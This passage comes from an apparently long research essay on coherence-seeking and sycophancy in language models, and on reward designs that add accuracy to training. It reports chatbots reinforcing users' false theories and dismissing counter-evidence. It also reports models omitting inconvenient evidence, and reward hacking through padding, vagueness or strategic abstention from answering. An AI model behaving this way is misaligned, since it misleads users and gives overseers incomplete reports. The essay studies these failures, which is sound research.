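The two failures can reinforce each other when a user brings a theory and the model helps develop it. The model may at first agree with the theory out of sycophancy. Twenty messages later, it has restated the theory, named its parts and suggested implications. Disagreeing would then contradict both the user and much of what the model has written.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines real conversations of this kind, in which a chatbot helped strengthen a user's false beliefs. The 2026 study classified 36.3% of the chatbots' messages as reflective summaries, which restate what the user has said. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, once describing an idea as the sort that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". Chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the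 user's theory.

A reflective summary can contribute to both sycophancy and coherence-seeking. It pleases the user, and it restates the theory in the model's own words, which later messages can build on. However, these logs come from conversations that had already gone badly, so they can't show how often ordinary conversations do. They also can't show whether a chatbot dismisses evidence to please the user or to protect the theory.

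Simulated conversations allow more control. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a user and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. Some of its 30 opening prompts are about developing a theory. GPT-5 grades each of the chatbot's replies on nine criteria, including pushback, sycophancy and reinforcement of delusions. None of the nine measures whether the chatbot is sticking to its own earlier claims, so the benchmark can detect a spiral but can't show whether sycophancy or coherence-seeking caused it.

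A user who treats a chatbot's support as evidence can quickly become too confident in a theory. Suppose the user gives the theory a 10% chance and treats each supportive reply as twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Ten such replies multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the user's estimate to 99%. If the chatbot would have supported the theory whether or not it was true, the replies provide no evidence, and the estimate should still be 10%.

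*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule but don't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. Users almost never became more than 99% sure of something false (a "catastrophic spiral") with an impartial chatbot, but they did so more often as the chatbot became more sycophantic. Hallucination also caused spirals when the chatbot wasn't sycophantic, and adding sycophancy made them more frequent. A model that invents facts to hold a theory together could therefore mislead a user without any tendency to agree with them. The simulation shows that this can happen to an idealised user, but it doesn't measure how often it happens to real people.

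A long conversation doesn't seem to be enough by itself to increase inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding before the question, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points. Conversations that revealed a user's personality raised it by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user. But the models received all of these conversations ready-made, so they weren't defending a theory they had helped to develop.

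Coherence-seeking and sycophancy can combine, as one result from the rubric experiment suggests. Two of the 20 values concerned narrative. The rubric for one of them, "narrative integrity", had the judge reward replies that accept the user's framing and penalise those that "undermine the coherence of their story". Training on it produced 4.66 points more inappropriate agreement than training on its opposite, the second-largest gap among the 20 values.

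In this rare case, researchers trained a model on something close to a narrative score and measured whether it endorsed claims it should have challenged. But the rubric rewarded replies that protect the *user's* story, so the result is little evidence of how a model behaves when it protects its own. The opposite rubric also instructed the judge to reward replies that question the user's account, which probably explains part of the gap. The researchers tested only one small model, trained once on each rubric.

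A researcher could separate the two failures by having a user develop a theory with the model over 15 messages, then say they no longer believe it. A sycophantic model should abandon the theory too, while a coherence-seeking model should keep defending it or find a way to fit the user's doubts into it.

### Is coherence-seeking just sycophancy towards the grader?

A sceptic might say that the distinction disappears during training, because the model is rewarded for producing what the grader likes. On this view, the model is pleasing its audience whether the grader likes agreement or neat explanations. Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy broadly enough to allow this, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways.

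Shapira and colleagues' formula further supports the sceptic, because it works just as well when $p$ is the chance that a report omits the temperature log instead of the chance that it agrees with the user. A grader who prefers reports without the log will make them more common in the same way that a grader who prefers agreement makes agreement more common. So if coherence-seeking comes from a human or model grader, it has the same source as much of sycophancy.

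But sycophancy depends on the user's opinion, so two managers with opposite theories would get opposite reports, whereas a preference for neat explanations would give them much the same report. That preference would affect even a manager who had no theory and wanted to know the truth. Similarly, a grader who has never considered what spoiled the vaccine can still prefer a report with no loose ends.

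Eliminating sycophancy would not necessarily stop a model from favoring coherence over accuracy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user's false belief. If the clinic's manager states no belief, the penalty is zero and the tidy report keeps its full reward, so the model could still leave out the log.

The sceptic's claim also fails when the reward doesn't come from anyone's approval. A majority-vote reward only counts matching answers. Calling its effects sycophancy would stretch the word to cover any training that raises a score. Next-word prediction alone may also produce coherence-seeking, without any reward. Kumaran and colleagues' result doesn't settle whether it can, because the models they tested had already been through post-training.

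To measure how much of coherence-seeking comes from the grader, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with a grader that rewards neat reports and the other with a grader that rewards reports that mention loose ends. If only the second copy reported the log to a user with no opinion, the difference between the graders would explain it. If both copies left the log out, even though the second had learned to mention loose ends in other files, the cause would more likely be the model's earlier training.

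## Adding accuracy to the training reward

A grader that rewards a model for mentioning conflicting evidence could teach it to report the temperature log, but might also teach it to invent conflicts when all the evidence agrees. Developers can avoid this by rewarding accuracy. They can add an accuracy score to the quality score, set a minimum for accuracy, or check each claim against sources.

### Adding the two scores

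Write $Q$ for the quality of a report and $A$ for its accuracy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest combined reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = (1-w)\,Q + w\,A$$

The tidy report scores 1 for quality on the story scale, and the full report scores 2/3. Suppose a careful checker who has the whole file gives the tidy report 0.25 for accuracy and the full report 1.

| Weight on accuracy (w) | Tidy report | Full report |
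|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The full report gets a higher reward than the tidy one when $w$ exceeds $4/13$, or about 0.31. In general, the weight must exceed $\Delta Q/(\Delta Q + \Delta A)$, where $\Delta Q$ is the tidy report's lead in quality and $\Delta A$ is the full report's lead in accuracy. The weight needed therefore differs between incidents. If the missing finding mattered less and the tidy report scored 0.75 for accuracy, the weight would have to exceed 0.57. A developer who chose 0.4 for every incident would train the model to report the log but leave out the less important finding.

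Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried several weights when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before writing long factual answers. Their software split each answer into claims, searched the web for evidence and had a language model decide which claims the evidence supported. The reward was

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + a\,\log(1+F) + b\,W$$

where $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number with support. $W$ is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 if not.

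| Weight on detail (a) | Weight on judged quality (b) | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

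Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers more accurate but less helpful. Adding a reward for detail raised accuracy further, but only because the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model called him an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Giving judged quality a small weight in the reward largely fixed this and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

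So a weighted sum can work, at least when accuracy has most of the weight. But these figures all come from automatic checks. The final accuracy test used the same method as the reward, with different models, so part of the gain may come from adapting to that method. GPT-4o judged overall helpfulness, which isn't the same as narrative quality.

### Setting a minimum for accuracy

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can maximise quality while requiring average accuracy to stay above a floor $\tau$:

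$$\max_\pi \; E_\pi[Q] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_\pi[A] \ge \tau$$

In practice, training maximises $Q + \mu A$, raising the multiplier $\mu$ when accuracy is below the floor and lowering it when accuracy is above, so the developer no longer has to guess the weight.

Suppose the floor is 0.7 and every report the model writes is either tidy or full. The model meets the floor if 60% of its reports are full, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. A higher share of full reports would lower its quality score, so the best model by this standard still omits the log from 40% of its reports. The multiplier settles at 4/9, where the two kinds of report get the same reward. This is the same trade-off as a weight of 4/13.

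Setting a minimum accuracy for each report prevents this. If any report with accuracy below 0.7 gets no reward, the tidy report scores 0 and the full report scores 2/3. The audio-description training works in much the same way, giving a coherence bonus only to sufficiently accurate lines.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) applied constraints to a different problem in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using one score for word overlap with the real reply and another for matching its intent. Pushing either score too high made the text worse on other automatic measures. They therefore found the point where each score stopped being useful and trained the model to reach those values while changing as little as possible. This worked better than training on a fixed weighted sum of the scores, but targets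 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Finding the right targets also required some access to the true objective, so a developer who wants accuracy would have to check some answers by hand.

The experiments with GPT-2 didn't measure accuracy. Later work has extended the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) replaces the simple scores with a reward model built from a language model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a general version with one main objective and minimum scores on the others. A quality reward with a minimum accuracy score would take this form.

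### Checking claims against sources

Three other experiments rewarded accuracy in different ways. In the table, a dash means that the main results give no figure.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Detail | Declined to answer | Style or judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B (2023) | True claims in biographies: 70% to 90% | True claims per biography: 12.2 to 17.1 | – | GPT-4 found it less conversational in 66% of samples |
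| All-or-nothing source check, Qwen3-8B (2025) | True claims in long answers: 38% to 63% | True claims per biography: 8.8 to 8.6 | 55% of short factual questions after training | Win rate in a chat test: 54.7% to 53.9% |
| Three-way reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | Correct answers: 49% to 57%; wrong answers: 44% to 19% | – | 8% to 24% | – |

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a model write ten biographies of each person, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and trained the model to write more like the versions with a larger share of true claims. Human checkers confirmed the improvement in accuracy for the older Llama 1, whose score on biographies rose from 58% to 85%.

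The tuned models also wrote in a plainer, less story-like style, and one sample output presented accurate facts out of chronological order. Selecting for accuracy seems to have reduced narrative quality somewhat, although the evidence is a few examples and GPT-4's ratings of 32 to 40 samples per model.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward in RL. An answer earned 1 if a language model found no contradiction between it and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise, so a single false claim reduced the reward to 0. If every claim had an independent 95% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims would earn the reward 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims only 21%. The model learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. Its biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 but kept nearly all the true ones.

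In the same study, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to maximize only the overall quality rating, from 0 to 10, that an LLM judge gave its answers. The share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, and a smaller model's rose from 66.2% to 68.1%. Rewards based on fact-checking lowered both figures, so further training alone can't explain the increases. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1. However, the larger model gave slightly fewer wrong answers to short questions after training with the judge. The judge also rated quality in general rather than narrative quality specifically.

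Checking claims also takes a lot of computing. The original version of the method that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used took about two minutes per answer. They reduced this to under five seconds by running many checks at once, using eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 high-end processors. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks the final answer and also checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against the evidence. That could help with discounting, because a correct guess would no longer earn full reward if the reasoning behind it was unsupported.

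### Saying less, playing safe and declining to answer

A reward for accuracy is also a proxy, and models learn to raise it without becoming more useful. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set only a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model earned the reward with very short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. When the reward was instead the share of claims that sources supported, the model wrote vaguer answers, and its win rate in the chat test fell from 54.7% to 42.2%. This reward favors vagueness because a general claim such as "Refrigerators need regular maintenance" is more likely to be supported than any claim about what spoiled the vaccine.

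Declining to answer is harder to judge, because it is sometimes right. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and a separate reward $a$ for "I don't know". If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)$ on average, so it should answer only when

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

The researchers varied $a$ on a set of factual questions that came with search results:

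| Reward for declining (a) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the setting from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered the share of correct ones by less than four points. Raising it again to 0.5 removed more correct answers than wrong ones. The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

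A model can have a low error rate because it declines questions it could answer. The researchers compared their method with R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it has repeatedly failed. On school mathematics, R-Tuning reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 6.4%, but the model declined 91.3% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward answered 84.6% correctly.

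The three-way reward can still favour an overconfident report. Suppose there is a 69% chance, given the log, that the compressor was at fault. Naming the compressor then scores 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 on average, while leaving the cause open scores 0. A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer would reverse this, because naming a cause would score higher only if the model were more than 75% sure. Neither version rewards the most accurate statement, that the compressor is the most likely cause at 69%.

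A reward that neither checks answers nor requires them can train a model to stop giving usable ones. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a score for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and prove that never answering is an optimal strategy for such a score if answering doesn't affect the style.

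The experiment itself is weaker evidence that the model acted strategically. The model had to put its answer last, responses were limited to 256 tokens, and most reached that limit after training. Many answers may therefore have been cut off, as Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge. The study also had no accuracy reward for the model to game, and it consists of one training run.

Sahoo and Shenk calculate that correctness would need a weight above about 2 in the reward for a short correct answer to outscore the trained model's typical response, because a bare "yes" or "no" scored about 2 points less for style. But this assumes the answer is certain to be right. Before training, the model was right 55.6% of the time when it answered, so answering would gain only 0.11 points on average for each unit of weight. At that success rate, the weight would have to be about 19.

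### What a claim check can't find

Checking a report's claims measures precision, the share of those claims that are true, but not recall, the share of the relevant evidence that the report includes. If all the tidy report's claims are true, a claim checker would give it 1 for accuracy instead of 0.25. It would then score higher than the full report at every weight below 1, and would pass any accuracy floor.

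Recall is harder to measure because it requires identifying what an answer leaves out. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably list every relevant fact for an open-ended question, so they counted supported claims instead. This rewards detail, but a model can raise its count by adding five more facts about the compressor and still omit the log.

A completeness check needs a list of evidence that doesn't come from the report. At the clinic, the file already provides one. For a research report, somebody other than the writer has to search for evidence, including evidence against the main conclusion. The check also has to penalise omissions, which the auditor in the courtroom experiment didn't do despite having a list.

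The check also has to weigh each finding by how much it should change the conclusion. The tidy report includes five of the six findings, or 83%. Suppose those five together make a compressor fault four times as likely relative to other causes, and the omitted log makes it one-tenth as likely. If we measure the evidence by the logarithms of these factors, which add up for independent evidence, the report covers only 38% of it.

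Finally, the checker has to compare the report's stated confidence with the evidence. Otherwise, a report that mentions the log in an appendix but still calls the compressor the certain cause would get full marks.

### Settling the findings before writing

Another approach is to separate the investigation from the writing. The model first records its claims, the evidence for and against each one, and its confidence in each. At this stage, it is rewarded only for accuracy and completeness. The model then turns the record into prose and receives a quality score only if another model recovers the same claims and confidence levels from the prose. This second check compares two short texts, so it takes much less work than returning to the sources.

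The reward for the prose must not affect how the model writes the record. If one reward trained both steps, the model could learn to write records that make good stories instead of accurate records, and the prose would then have no accurate record to draw on. Protocols that make agents record their beliefs provide a suitable format, but they don't prevent this problem by themselves.

In the work on summaries, researchers merged conflicting views before the writing started, which tested part of this idea without training. None of the training experiments above fixes the findings first and then rewards the prose separately, so they don't show how much accuracy this approach would preserve.

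Establishing the facts in one step and writing them up in another could repair some of the damage that accuracy training does to style. For example, the writing step could put the facts of a biography back in chronological order without changing them. But if the facts are fixed after the first step, any mistakes in them will remain, and the writing step can't resolve conflicts in the evidence.
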